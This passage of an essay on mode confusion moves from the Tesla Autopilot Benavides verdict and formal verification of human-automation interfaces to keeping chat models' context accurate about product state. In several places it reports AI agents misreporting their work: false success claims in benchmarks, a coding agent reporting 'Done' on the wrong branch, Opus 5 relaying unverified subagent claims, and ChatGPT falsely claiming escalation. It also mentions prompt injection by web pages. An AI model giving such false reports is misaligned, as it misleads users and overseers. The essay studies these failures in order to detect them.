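But McGee was also wrong about what the car would do. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it would not stop for stop signs. According to the plaintiffs, however, he believed that it would stop for a parked car. He knew the system was on, but he was apparently mistaken about the state he had put it in with his foot, in which the car steered as usual while cruise control no longer braked. The steering may have made that harder to notice by giving him the impression that the system was working normally.

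We can't tell whether a correct belief would have kept his eyes on the road. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that his phone might have distracted him in a car without Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the final drive, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

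In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to go to trial. The failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to learn about Autopilot's risks from the manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). The manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. A driver who had never read the manual could reasonably conclude from this that Autosteer was suitable there.

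In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla has to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was pending when business groups filed a brief in July asking the court to set the verdict aside, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

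The percentages divide legal responsibility. The jury did not have to decide how much of the crash was due to mode confusion and how much to inattention, so the percentages don't measure that. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes a later fatal crash, also on a surface street, in which the driver, like McGee, pressed the accelerator while using driver assistance. He was driving far above the speed limit.

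### Remedies and their measured effects

Manufacturers could reduce mode confusion by offering fewer modes. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. A manufacturer that wants to sell Level 3 can hardly limit its cars to Level 2, but it can simplify the transitions between levels. Kim and colleagues recommend that the car always follow the same rule when a mode ends, whatever mode came before.

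The car can also announce a change before it happens. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* tested this in an online simulation in which people thought aloud while they watched the drive. The announcements helped them understand what was about to happen without overloading them or making them rely on the car too much. But the system can announce only changes it can predict, so an announcement could not have helped the drivers who accidentally switched off Level 2 with a foot.

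The table lists these results with those from the studies above. The researchers measured different things, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One automated mode instead of two | Mode errors | Fewer errors |
| Announcing changes in advance | Understanding in an online simulation | Better, without overload |
| Adding a sound to the visual signal | Whether drivers noticed an accidental deactivation | Drivers still missed it |
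| A simpler or more complex display | Whether viewers recognised what the system was doing | No difference in recognising cruise control's status |
| A short introduction to the icons | The same | Better for lane centring, no better for cruise control |
| Warnings to hold the wheel | Whether a visual message led to a tone | A tone followed 7 of 20 messages |
| A less suggestive name | Belief that hands-free driving is safe | 33% or less, against 48% for "Autopilot" |

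The failure of the added sound in Wilson and colleagues' study is discouraging because a distinct sound for each mode is an obvious remedy. It does not prove that sounds are useless, since in Banks and colleagues' study the tone usually got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel when the visual message had not. But that tone was an instruction to hold the wheel, whereas a driver who hears a chime for a change of mode has to remember what it means.

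Mueller and colleagues conclude that training improved drivers' detection of notifications that might require action, but not of icons that show a continuing status. What drivers are first told about a system can also be hard to correct. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding* describes an experiment in which 90 drivers received training on a Level 2 system with an invented name. Differences in their understanding and confidence before the drive often persisted afterwards, and some grew. If a salesperson oversells the system, a test drive may therefore strengthen a buyer's mistaken impression.

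For training to help, drivers also have to take it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) developed four possible training formats, from a booklet to interactive lessons while driving, and ran an on-road experiment on whether people engage with the materials they are given. This is worth studying, since the two sides in the Benavides case disagreed about whether McGee had read his manual.

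Driver monitoring addresses attention more than mode confusion. A camera can detect that a driver is looking down at a phone, but not that a driver looking ahead wrongly expects the car to brake. Super Cruise monitored drivers' gaze, yet its users were the most comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Perhaps they felt safe because the car was monitoring them, or because it let them take their hands off the wheel. The survey can't show whether they also looked away more.

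Monitoring also has to have consequences. McGee's car had repeatedly detected his inattention, but he could restore Autopilot by parking for a moment. A longer lockout after repeated strikeouts might have kept him from using Autopilot that day, though it would not have stopped him from speeding or dropping his phone.

Engineers could also remove the states that are hardest to understand. Tesla could have designed Autopilot to stop steering when the driver overrode cruise control, as the Volvo did. The driver would then have had to hold the wheel and would have felt that the car was no longer steering. But a driver who briefly pressed the accelerator to pass a lorry could unexpectedly lose automatic steering at high speed. A safer version would keep steering for a few seconds, sound a warning, and hand over only once the driver was holding the wheel. None of the experiments above tested such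 a design.

### What carries over to chat products

Like drivers, chat users often learn about a mode from what the system does. Drivers in Wilson and colleagues' study noticed the car's speed, and people who complained about ChatGPT's router in September 2025 had noticed a change in its replies. But a car that has stopped steering soon drifts, which gives the driver physical evidence, even if late. Switching off memory in a chat product need not change the next reply, so if memory stays on despite the setting, the user may find out only when an old conversation turns up in a new one.

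Claude Code's plan mode closely parallels the partly overridden Autopilot, because its label apparently stays the same when the software is not blocking edits. In both products, what the user can observe looks normal while a protection is missing. The message in McGee's car did identify the missing protection, but it appeared once, more than a minute before he needed it. A coding agent could display "edits not blocked" for as long as that was true.

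Some users will also be wrong about which mode comes next. Two of the drivers in Gothenburg expected the car to return to Level 2 after Level 3. When Anthropic moves a flagged conversation to another model, the menu stays on the new model, but a user might expect the original model to answer the next question. A notice could state which model will answer from now on, as well as which one has just answered.

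Reducing the number of modes is a much harder remedy to apply in a chat product. Drivers in the experiments had two or three modes to keep apart, while in a chat product the selected model, memory, web search, files and permissions can all vary separately. Seven on-or-off settings give 128 combinations. No display could give each combination its own icon, and most of the differences between them don't matter for a particular question. A chat product would do better to show the one or two settings that affect what the user is about to do.

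Chat products have more time than cars to explain things or ask questions. A driver can't stop in the middle of a bend to read an explanation, and a question on the screen might distract them. But a coding agent can wait for an answer before it deletes a database, and in most conversations a delay of a few seconds does little harm.

The most important difference is that a chat product can describe its own mode incorrectly. McGee's car never gave him a message saying it would brake for a parked vehicle, and its one message about cruise control was correct. The driving experiments test whether people notice and understand a signal, but not whether they still believe it after the same product has contradicted it in fluent language, as a chat model can.

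A talking system could also give drivers the explanation they lack when a mode ends. Kim and colleagues suggest that the car should provide this explanation, because people who don't know the cause may keep repeating the error. If a model received the current mode and the cause of the last change, it could tell the driver who said "I do not know why" that pressing the brake had switched Level 2 off. Without that information, it might wrongly cite worn lane markings, and the driver would keep pressing the pedal.

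## A method for finding contradictions before release

Experiments with drivers reveal mode confusion only in situations that come up during the drive. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) offers a way to search a design for mode confusion before anyone uses the machine. An analyst writes down how the machine behaves and, separately, how a user would expect it to behave after reading the display and the manual. The analyst then looks for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions contradict each other.

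### Comparing the machine with what its user expects

Both descriptions consist of states and transitions, where a transition is a change from one state to another together with the event that causes it, such as a button press or an automatic shift. The analyst starts the machine and the user's belief in matching states, applies each possible event to both, and records the resulting pair. The analyst then repeats this from every new pair until no more appear, which covers all possible sequences of events, including those no tester would think to try. The search ends because both lists of states are finite.

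Degani and Heymann look for three faults in these pairs. In an error state, the machine is in one mode while the user believes it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's description leaves out. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine can't make. Lemkin would have stayed in a blocking state if he had believed what Replit's agent told him about the rollback. Anyone who believed ChatGPT's announcement that a human was taking over was in an augmenting state.

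One of the paper's examples is a vehicle transmission with eight internal gears, grouped into the modes Low, Medium and High. The transmission shifts automatically within a mode, and the driver uses a lever to change modes. A simplified version with five gears is enough to show the problem.

| Gear | Display | Where pushing the lever up leads | What the driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Low | Medium | Medium |
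| L2 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| L3 | Low | High | Medium |
| M | Medium | High | High |
| H | High | No change | No change |

The search starts with the gearbox in L1 and a driver who believes it is in Low. After two automatic shifts the gearbox is in L3, and the driver is still right because L3 is a Low gear. Then the driver pushes the lever up, expecting Medium, but the gearbox goes to High. This mismatch is an error state. The display changes to "High", so the driver finds out, but only after the vehicle has shifted.

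Watching the display more carefully would not have helped, because it shows "Low" in all three gears. A better manual would not have helped much either, because the driver would learn only that pushing the lever up from Low leads to Medium or High, with no way to tell which.

### The smallest display that keeps the user correct

If the designer showed all five gears, the driver would have to keep track of details that make no difference. *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Heymann and Degani, 2007) gives a procedure for finding the smallest display that still lets the user predict every change that matters.

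The method starts from the distinctions the user needs, here the three modes. For each pair of internal states, the analyst checks whether one indicator could stand for both. Two states need separate indicators if they belong to different modes, or if the same event leads from them to two states that already need separate indicators. Separating one pair may mean that others must be separated too, so the analyst repeats the check until nothing changes, then sorts the states into as few groups as possible without grouping any two that need separate indicators.

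L1 and L2 can share an indicator, because pushing the lever up from either one leads to Medium. (The shifts into second and third gear count as different events, since the gearbox makes them at different speeds.) L3 needs its own indicator, so the driver needs four, perhaps "Low", "Low 3", "Medium" and "High". Alternatively, the engineers could keep the original three indicators by making the lever lead from L3 to Medium too.

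Seven settings can produce 128 combinations, but a chat product may not need a separate indicator for each, which makes this procedure more promising. If the user only needs to know whether the product is saving the chat, every combination with the same effect on saving can share an indicator. Several equally small displays may exist, and the procedure does not ensure that anyone will notice or understand the indicator, so designers would still have to test the displays on people.

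### Letting a computer do the search

The search is tedious by hand. Rushby (2002) automated it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. In model checking, a "model" is a formal description of a system, not a language model.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. The captain armed a function called altitude capture, which ends the climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off, and disarmed capture at the same moment. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said at 5,000 feet. Capture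 had in fact armed and then disarmed, and the only sign was a small window going blank. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables (its climbing mode and whether capture was armed) and the pilot's belief with one (whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen height). A program called Murφ then tried the events in every order. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. Rushby didn't know how closely this description matched the real autopilot, so the result demonstrates the method but isn't a finding about the aircraft.

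Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had proposed a fix after examining the design by hand. When Rushby added it, Murφ found a new error in which the autopilot unexpectedly disarmed capture when the pilot chose to hold the current altitude. Rushby undid that part of the fix, and Murφ found a third error, involving a second press of the capture button while the aircraft was levelling off. The search finished without an error only after he made the autopilot ignore that press. Each new check took minutes of work. A company that often edits its settings and system prompts would benefit most, because it could rerun the search after every edit.

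Rushby also allowed for a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random. This produced many errors. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. The pilot's belief was now correct after each action, though it could still be wrong in between, which Rushby considered harmless. In a chat, the user's belief has to be correct more often, because saving affects every message and a user can make a serious mistake just by typing, without touching a setting.

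Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, later applied the technique to systems that report their state to a driver. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface. A list that long needs prioritizing, but the search alone doesn't distinguish a mismatch that happens daily from one that happens once a year.

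*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle, Kun and colleagues, 2019) attaches probabilities to the user's beliefs. Each mode has a probability of changing into every other mode and a probability of producing each belief in the user. Suppose a product saves chats 80% of the time, and 5% of users in those chats wrongly think it doesn't. In the other 20% of chats, 20% of users wrongly think it does. The overall share of mistaken users is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. The two mistakes are equally common but not equally harmful, since the first exposes private messages and the second loses notes the user wanted to keep.

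Those figures are invented, and Janssen and colleagues had no measured figures for cars either. The number of links also grows quickly. With N modes and a catch-all for anything the analyst has overlooked, there can be up to 2(N + 1)² links, which is 32 for a car with three modes and 33,282 for 128 combinations of chat settings. Janssen and colleagues suggest ruling out implausible beliefs and recording the reasons. In the three-mode car, ruling out such beliefs removed only two links, while leaving out the catch-all removed 14.

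### Adding the language model as a third party

Rushby suggested extending the search to several operators, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller with different beliefs about the same flight. In a chat product, the language model is a third party because its context contains its own version of the product's state, which the model passes on to the user. The three-party check below illustrates how such an extension could work, but it is not an established method.

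With a single setting, such as chat saving, the product either saves the chat or doesn't, the user believes one or the other, and the model's context indicates one or the other. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. All three match in two of them. In four, the context differs from what the product does, so a model that answers faithfully from its context will give a false answer.

Suppose a conversation starts with saving on, and the system prompt includes that fact. The user turns saving off halfway through. The product stops saving and updates the screen, but sends nothing to the model.

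| Step | What the product does | What the user believes | What the context indicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation starts | Saves | On | On | All agree |
| The user turns saving off | Doesn't save | Off | On | The context is out of date |
| The user asks, "Is this chat being saved?" | Doesn't save | Off | On | The model answers "Yes", which is false |
| The user believes the answer | Doesn't save | On | On | The user is now wrong too |

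At the second step, the screen and the replies don't yet contain a false statement, so a tester who checked only those would find nothing wrong. The search, however, would already report the mismatch.

One message removes the error: "The user has turned saving off. The product is not storing new messages." The product software has to add it to the context when the setting changes, before the model writes its next reply. The search then reaches only the two combinations that contain no disagreement. If the user later forgets the setting and asks, the model answers correctly, which serves the same purpose as Rushby's light.

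The message and the screen should both take the setting from the storage system. Suppose the user turns saving off and the switch moves, but a storage fault makes the product keep saving. The old system prompt still lists saving as on, which happens to be correct. If the switch sends the message, the model will tell the user that saving is off, the screen will show the same, and both will be wrong. This is worse than an open contradiction because the user has no reason to doubt either of them. A check that only compared the screen with the model's replies would miss the fault because the two agree.

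### Outdated notes and vague alerts

A product that puts the setting in the context once and never updates it may do worse than one that leaves it out. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested seven models in five conversations in which the user changed or withdrew an earlier rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers added a note that still listed the old rule, the models followed it in 26 of 35, and with a corrected note, in none. The users in those conversations stated the change. Someone who changes a setting in the interface usually doesn't mention it, so the model would have even less reason to doubt an outdated note.

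The message should also contain the new value. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe an agent that reads in a shop's files that free shipping starts at 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent doesn't see the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, it wrongly answers no. To measure such errors, they gave three models 40 questions each about a set of documents and changed a document right after the model had read it. The results below are totals for the three models.

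| What happened after the change | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 59 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 80 |
| A tool that showed the old and new text, which the model had to use | 105 |
| Software that corrected the old text, or removed it and made the model read the file again | 120 |

A bare alert fixed only about a third of the errors, although the model could have reread the file. These results probably overstate how well the first two methods work, because the questions came from a public collection and the changed documents returned to the original facts, so a model might have known some of the answers from training. It could not know from training whether a particular user has just turned saving off.

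### Testing what the model writes

The search is exhaustive only for the states on the analyst's list. In a real product, even "saving" has more than two states, because turning it off may leave earlier messages in storage, and the company may keep unsaved chats for a while to check for abuse. The model can make statements about any of this, but the illustration has no place for "It's only stored on your device", which is neither "on" nor "off", or for "I can't see that setting", which would be the honest answer when the context contains nothing about saving. An analyst can add "unknown" as a third value for the model, which makes twelve combinations, but no list will cover everything a model might write.

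The model may also contradict a fact in its context. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test in which models simulate software, the prompt listed a task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 had to predict the result of marking the task as completed, but its output described the task as already completed. The model wasn't talking to a user, but the error would be the same in a chat. The search can establish that the model had the right fact at the right moment, but developers have to run the model to test whether its reply uses that fact.

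Several recent tests compare an agent's statements with the true state of a simulated system. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), in which agents book trips, checks whether the prices and totals that the agent gives the user match the charges and bookings in the database. *HINTBench* (2026) has a separate category for false reports of state, such as telling the user that five files have uploaded when two failed. Tests of the voice model *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) check the final database and, separately, whether the agent truthfully reported a new reservation's reference and expiry time. The second check is useful because an agent can make a correct booking and still give the customer the wrong reference number.

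The closest existing test to a three-party check is probably the telecom part of the *τ²-Bench* benchmark (Barres and Dong, 2025). A simulated customer and an agent both have tools that act on the same changing system, so the customer can find out what is true without asking the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analysed 9,876 runs of this benchmark, 1,730 of which failed. The agent falsely claimed success in nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail parts, where only the agent could act, compared with 3% of those in the telecom part.

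The paper offers as a hypothesis that agents make fewer false claims when the user can check them, but only one of its domains allowed such checking. The lower rate there may also partly reflect how the paper identified false claims, which was by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" followed by a verb. An agent that talks a customer through repairing a phone may write such phrases less often than one that issues refunds.

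Sometimes the software gives the agent false information. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a case in MedAgentBench, a test that uses medical records, where the software returns a message that an entry was written although no record changes. The benchmark grades the message rather than the record, so the agent passes. In the three-party check, the context and the user's belief would agree but both be wrong, as with the faulty storage system. A more honest model would make the same false statement, and only a comparison with the record would expose it.

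Companies have begun to run such tests on their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's published reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, which are agents working under it, without verifying them. Adding a subagent to the check as a fourth party would double the number of combinations to 16.

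Testers also have to compare the agent's statement with the right part of the system. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had put the changes in a new branch (a separate line of versions), while the request it was meant to update tracked a branch elsewhere. A tester who had listed only "tests passed" and "changes uploaded" as states to check would have accepted the report.

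A chat company could combine the search with these tests. The search supplies sequences of events, such as turning saving off, on and off again in one conversation. The company runs each sequence with the actual model, asks about the setting in many different wordings, and compares the answers with the storage system's records. Unlike the search, these runs can't prove that no error remains. If 300 independent runs produce no false answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence), or up to 10,000 false answers per million users who ask.

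## What the model should be told, and by which route

Once a test finds a false answer about chat saving, the company has to decide whether and how to tell the model the right fact. It could train the model on the fact, write it into the system prompt, insert a message whenever the setting changes, or give the model a tool to look up the setting. It could also leave the model uninformed and teach it to answer "I can't see that" and direct the user to the screen. Most products will need several of these routes, because some facts stay true for years and others change whenever a user changes a setting.

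| Route | How the fact reaches the model | Delay after a change | Cost | Privacy risk | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples | Months, or until the next model | High for every change | Low for general facts, high for anything personal | The model gives an old fact as current |
| Fixed system prompt | The company writes it at the start of every conversation | Until someone edits the prompt | Space in every context | Low, since all users get the same text | A line goes out of date, or a general rule doesn't fit this user |
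| Inserted message | The product software adds it when the state changes | None by the next reply | Engineering work for each setting | The user's settings stay in the context | The software misses an event |
| Query tool | The model asks and the software answers | None, if the model asks | A tool description and an extra step | Limited to what the model looks up | The model answers without asking |
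| "I can't see that" | The developer teaches the model to admit the gap | None | The user has to look | Almost none | The model denies knowing something it could have found out |

### Why trained product knowledge goes stale

Training suits facts that will stay true for as long as anyone uses the model, such as the fact that it is a language model. Most facts about a chat product don't last that long. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the first half of November 2026 list new security controls on the 5th, a way for companies to track spending by project on the 6th, and, on the 12th, Claude Meetings, a beta feature that lets Claude join a Google Meet call and take notes. Claude Fable 5.2 was available by 9 November, so unless Anthropic had prepared training examples in advance, even its newest model had not been trained on the feature.

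These errors build up. Suppose a model learns 200 facts about its product, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month. After ten months, the chance that a given fact still holds is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so around 37 of the 200 will be wrong. The model has no way to identify the outdated facts, and it will state them as fluently as the rest. Retraining would correct them, but it is impractical to retrain and retest a model after every small interface change.

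### Product facts in Anthropic's system prompt

Editing a system prompt takes minutes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts in its apps serve partly to supply up-to-date information, such as the company's current models and products. The updates do not apply to the API, so a company that builds its own chatbot on Claude has to put these facts in its own prompt. Outsiders can't check everything that Anthropic's own users get, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

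Users can change models halfway through a conversation, so Anthropic includes a line of fewer than 30 words about this in the Opus 5 prompt. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that earlier messages naming a different model "may still be accurate". Without this line, Opus 5 might see "I am Claude Fable 5.2" in an earlier reply, wrongly take it for a mistake and apologise. The line is the same for every user, so it can't identify which model wrote which message.

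Other lines in the prompt are out of date. In the passage on redirected queries, Anthropic still describes the arrangement as "very recent", five months after it released Claude Fable 5. It invites Opus 5 to quote a blog post that calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model", although the same prompt lists Claude Opus 5.5. According to the quotation, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure is about Fable 5, and a user who had selected Fable 5.2 could easily take it to apply to that model. Another published version of the passage names only Fable 5, so somebody apparently added Fable 5.1 and 5.2 later without updating the quotation. These errors are small, but they remained in a prompt that Anthropic had revised within the previous two weeks, and a company with fewer people to maintain its prompt should expect worse ones.

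The most durable part of the product information is the statement of where it ends. After listing the products, Anthropic writes that Claude's "product knowledge ends here" and that details may have changed. For anything else, the model should send people to the website. If a user had asked Opus 5 about Claude Meetings on 13 November, the model could not have described the feature unless Anthropic had edited the prompt again. But if it followed the rule, it would not have denied that the feature existed. The related instruction to say it doesn't know about message limits and prices goes back at least to May 2025, when Willison quoted an earlier version. The main change since then is the address of the support site.

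A fact can be true of a product but false of the model that is answering. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode assured a user that its underlying model, GPT-6, was "pretty much" the smartest available, then miscounted the letter "e" in "seventeen". According to the article, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so in the video.

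It isn't clear where GPT-Live-1 got the name. An older model is unlikely to have learned much about GPT-6 in training, so the name may have come from its prompt or from the user. If GPT-Live-1 had passed the question on, "GPT-6" might have been right for that one answer. This is another reason to attach a model name to each reply.

### Fields for the model and fields for the screen

When facts differ between users or change during a conversation, the product software has to select which ones to send to the model. OpenAI has published detailed rules on this for apps that other companies build inside ChatGPT. These apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Each app can display its own small interface, called a widget, in the conversation. OpenAI's *Reference* specifies where each part of a tool's result goes. The table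 applies these rules to an imaginary airline app.

| Field | What the airline might put in it | Does the model receive it? | Does the widget receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| structuredContent | Three flights with times and prices | Yes | Yes |
| content | "Found three flights" | Yes | Yes |
| _meta, in the tool's result | The full seat map | No | Yes |
| widgetDescription | "A seat map where the user can choose a seat" | Yes, when the widget loads | It describes the widget |

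The airline has a good reason to put the seat map in _meta, where the model can't see it. The model reads structuredContent word for word, and OpenAI asks developers to keep it concise. But if the developer also puts the cancellation terms in _meta, the passenger can read "non-refundable" on the screen while the model has to answer questions about refunds without the terms. OpenAI creates the same gap deliberately when it withholds ChatGPT's ads from the model, but the airline's developer may never have thought about it.

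OpenAI introduced widgetDescription to stop the model from narrating what the user can already see. It also gives the model a rough idea of what is on the screen, which most chat models lack. But the developer writes the description in advance, so it can't include what the user has clicked.

The fields don't always work as documented. *Widget receives toolOutput*, a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a model that received a tool's data and discussed it while the widget received nothing. The user would presumably have read a confident description of something missing from the screen. *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed* reports that the model seemed to use only structuredContent, although OpenAI documents both fields as visible to it. If the airline had put "prices exclude baggage" only in content, the model might have quoted the prices without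 that condition. Each fault comes from a single report, and OpenAI may have fixed them since. A developer can check for both by putting a different fact in each field and asking the model about them.

The labels that users see have limits too. A developer can set a status text of up to 64 characters to appear while a tool runs, and another for when it finishes, such as "Searching…" and "Results ready" in OpenAI's example. Since the developer writes both beforehand, "Results ready" would presumably appear even after a search that found nothing. Developers must also declare whether a tool only reads data or may delete it, but OpenAI warns that these declarations affect only how ChatGPT presents the action to the user. Like some of the coding agents' modes, they don't restrict what the tool does.

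In July 2026 OpenAI deprecated a setting because it left a tool's intended audience unclear. Its value "private" hid the tool from the model without specifying whether the app's interface could use it. With the replacement, the developer specifies whether the tool is for the model, the app or both. This is an improvement, since two programmers could easily interpret "private" in opposite ways.

### Updating the model after a click

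A passenger who clicks on seat 14C changes the app's state without writing a message. MCP Apps, the part of the standard that covers interfaces, provides a method called ui/update-model-context, which OpenAI describes as a way to use the interface's state to update what the model can see. In OpenAI's own extension, the widget saves a snapshot, which can have separate parts named modelContent and privateContent. The seat number could go in modelContent and the passport number in privateContent.

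OpenAI tells developers to save a snapshot after every "meaningful" interaction but leaves them to judge which interactions count. If the widget reports when the passenger chooses a seat but not when they give it up, the model will keep confirming seat 14C. A search like Rushby's would find this error quickly, provided the analyst had listed the cancel button among the events.

The method also takes its information from the interface, so it can be wrong in the same way as a message sent by the saving switch. Suppose the widget marks 14C as taken and updates the model, but another passenger booked the seat a second earlier, so the airline's server rejects the request. The widget could avoid a false confirmation by first reporting only that the passenger has requested 14C, then reporting the booking once the server confirms it.

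MCP Apps also lets an interface ask ChatGPT to post a message in the conversation. This suits a button such as "Compare these fares", but it's a poor way to report state. If the model treats the message as the user's own words, it may later write that the user asked for something they had only clicked on. This may have happened to the Cursor user who supposedly told the agent to implement a plan.

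The model can disclose anything the software puts in its context. It may repeat a setting in a document that the user shares, or pass it to another company's tool, and a malicious web page can instruct it to do either. The software should therefore give the model only the information it needs to answer. For example, the model can explain when the product would alert a user's trusted contact without knowing that person's name.

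### A tool for questions that few users ask

Some settings have too many combinations to describe in every conversation. According to OpenAI's developer changelog, ChatGPT users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask for permission always, only before changes, or only before important changes. Users can set this for each app, and company administrators can set defaults. With ten apps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arrangements. But a user who asks "Will you check with me before sending that email?" only needs to know the setting for the email app, which a tool could fetch directly from the software that manages permissions.

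Whether a tool adds fewer words than inserted messages depends on how many facts there are. Suppose one conversation in 500 includes a question about a setting. Putting a 20-word notice about that setting in every context adds 10,000 words across the 500. A tool also needs a description in every context, because the model can't use a tool it hasn't been told about. At 60 words each, the descriptions add 30,000 words, plus perhaps 100 for the one request and its answer. The notice is shorter for one setting, but notices for 40 settings would add 400,000 words, while the tool might need hardly more than before.

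Products can shorten the prompt by leaving out tool descriptions until the model searches for them. According to daily.dev, a site for software developers, Anthropic added such a search to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, with an instruction to search before claiming that a capability is unavailable. A model without that instruction would probably treat a tool missing from its context as one it didn't have.

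A model may also not use the tool, as the weak results for bare alerts about changed files suggest. For a setting with serious consequences, the product software should run the query itself whenever a message mentions the subject. The model then receives the result as an inserted message, though some of the queries will be unnecessary.

The result of a query can also become outdated. If the model looks up the saving setting at noon and the user changes it at 12:30, the old answer is still in the context at 1:00. A timestamp on the result would help only if it led the model to check again.

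A query about the company's own settings need not send anything outside the company, but when ChatGPT calls a connected app, it can include the user's language, approximate location and an anonymised identifier. Someone who asks only whether an airline app has saved their seat may therefore reveal roughly where they are.

### When "I can't see that" is the best answer

No company will give the model every fact, so the model needs a good way to answer questions about the facts it lacks. If a user asks whether a chat is temporary, it could reply, "I can't see that setting from here. If the chat is temporary, the screen should say so." This is more useful than "I don't know" because it tells the user where to find the answer. The model shouldn't say exactly where on the screen to look, since designers move labels. Anthropic is more cautious and tells Opus 5 not to give any instructions for using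 the app.

Users can't always look at the screen. In the same prompt, Anthropic mentions that the Claude iPhone app extends voice mode to the car through Apple CarPlay. A driver who asks whether Claude keeps a record of their conversation shouldn't have to read a label to find out, and a blind user may be unable to read it if the app doesn't work well with a screen reader. The product has to supply the fact for these users, so voice products have a stronger reason than products with a screen to send state to the model.

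The model also has to keep this habit when asked a second time, which ChatGPT did not do after admitting to Riehl that it could not open his link. Testers should therefore repeat the question, impatiently or in distress. The tests should also include contexts that contain the fact. If a developer asks 100 questions and supplies the answer in the context for only 50, a model that always replies "I can't see that" is right when the answer is missing and useless when it is there. Training could easily produce such a model if the developer rewarded only honest admissions of ignorance.

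### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks of the model

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that falsely told a user that it had escalated their conversation, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, would fail this standard.

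In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) noted that users may not be aware of system messages, and that a model running through the API can't know whether there is a user apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what such a user sees. A developer might display the whole reply, shorten it, or use it only as input for another program, so the model has no basis for writing "as you can see above".

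The same edition describes a gap that many ChatGPT users will never have noticed. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software leaves some of it out, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. If the user can still scroll up to an omitted message containing their daughter's name, a model that denies ever having read the name will seem broken or dishonest. With a short note in the context that the software has omitted earlier messages, the model could ask for the name instead. The interface could mark the gap too, but it would have to mark individual messages. Software that selects by relevance can leave gaps anywhere, so a single line across the conversation might not be accurate.

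Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them philosophically and practically similar. The new one has several pages on using context. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without revealing private information, and should use such details silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for a user's taste in restaurants but less so for product state. A user who finds an unexpected personal detail in a reply may want to know that memory is on, and a model that uses the detail silently doesn't tell them.

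OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. Under the 2025 rules, explicit instructions from a developer or user override user-level principles, so a developer could presumably ask an agent for short reports that omit side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference. Either way, the change is another reason for products to use their own logs to list deletions.

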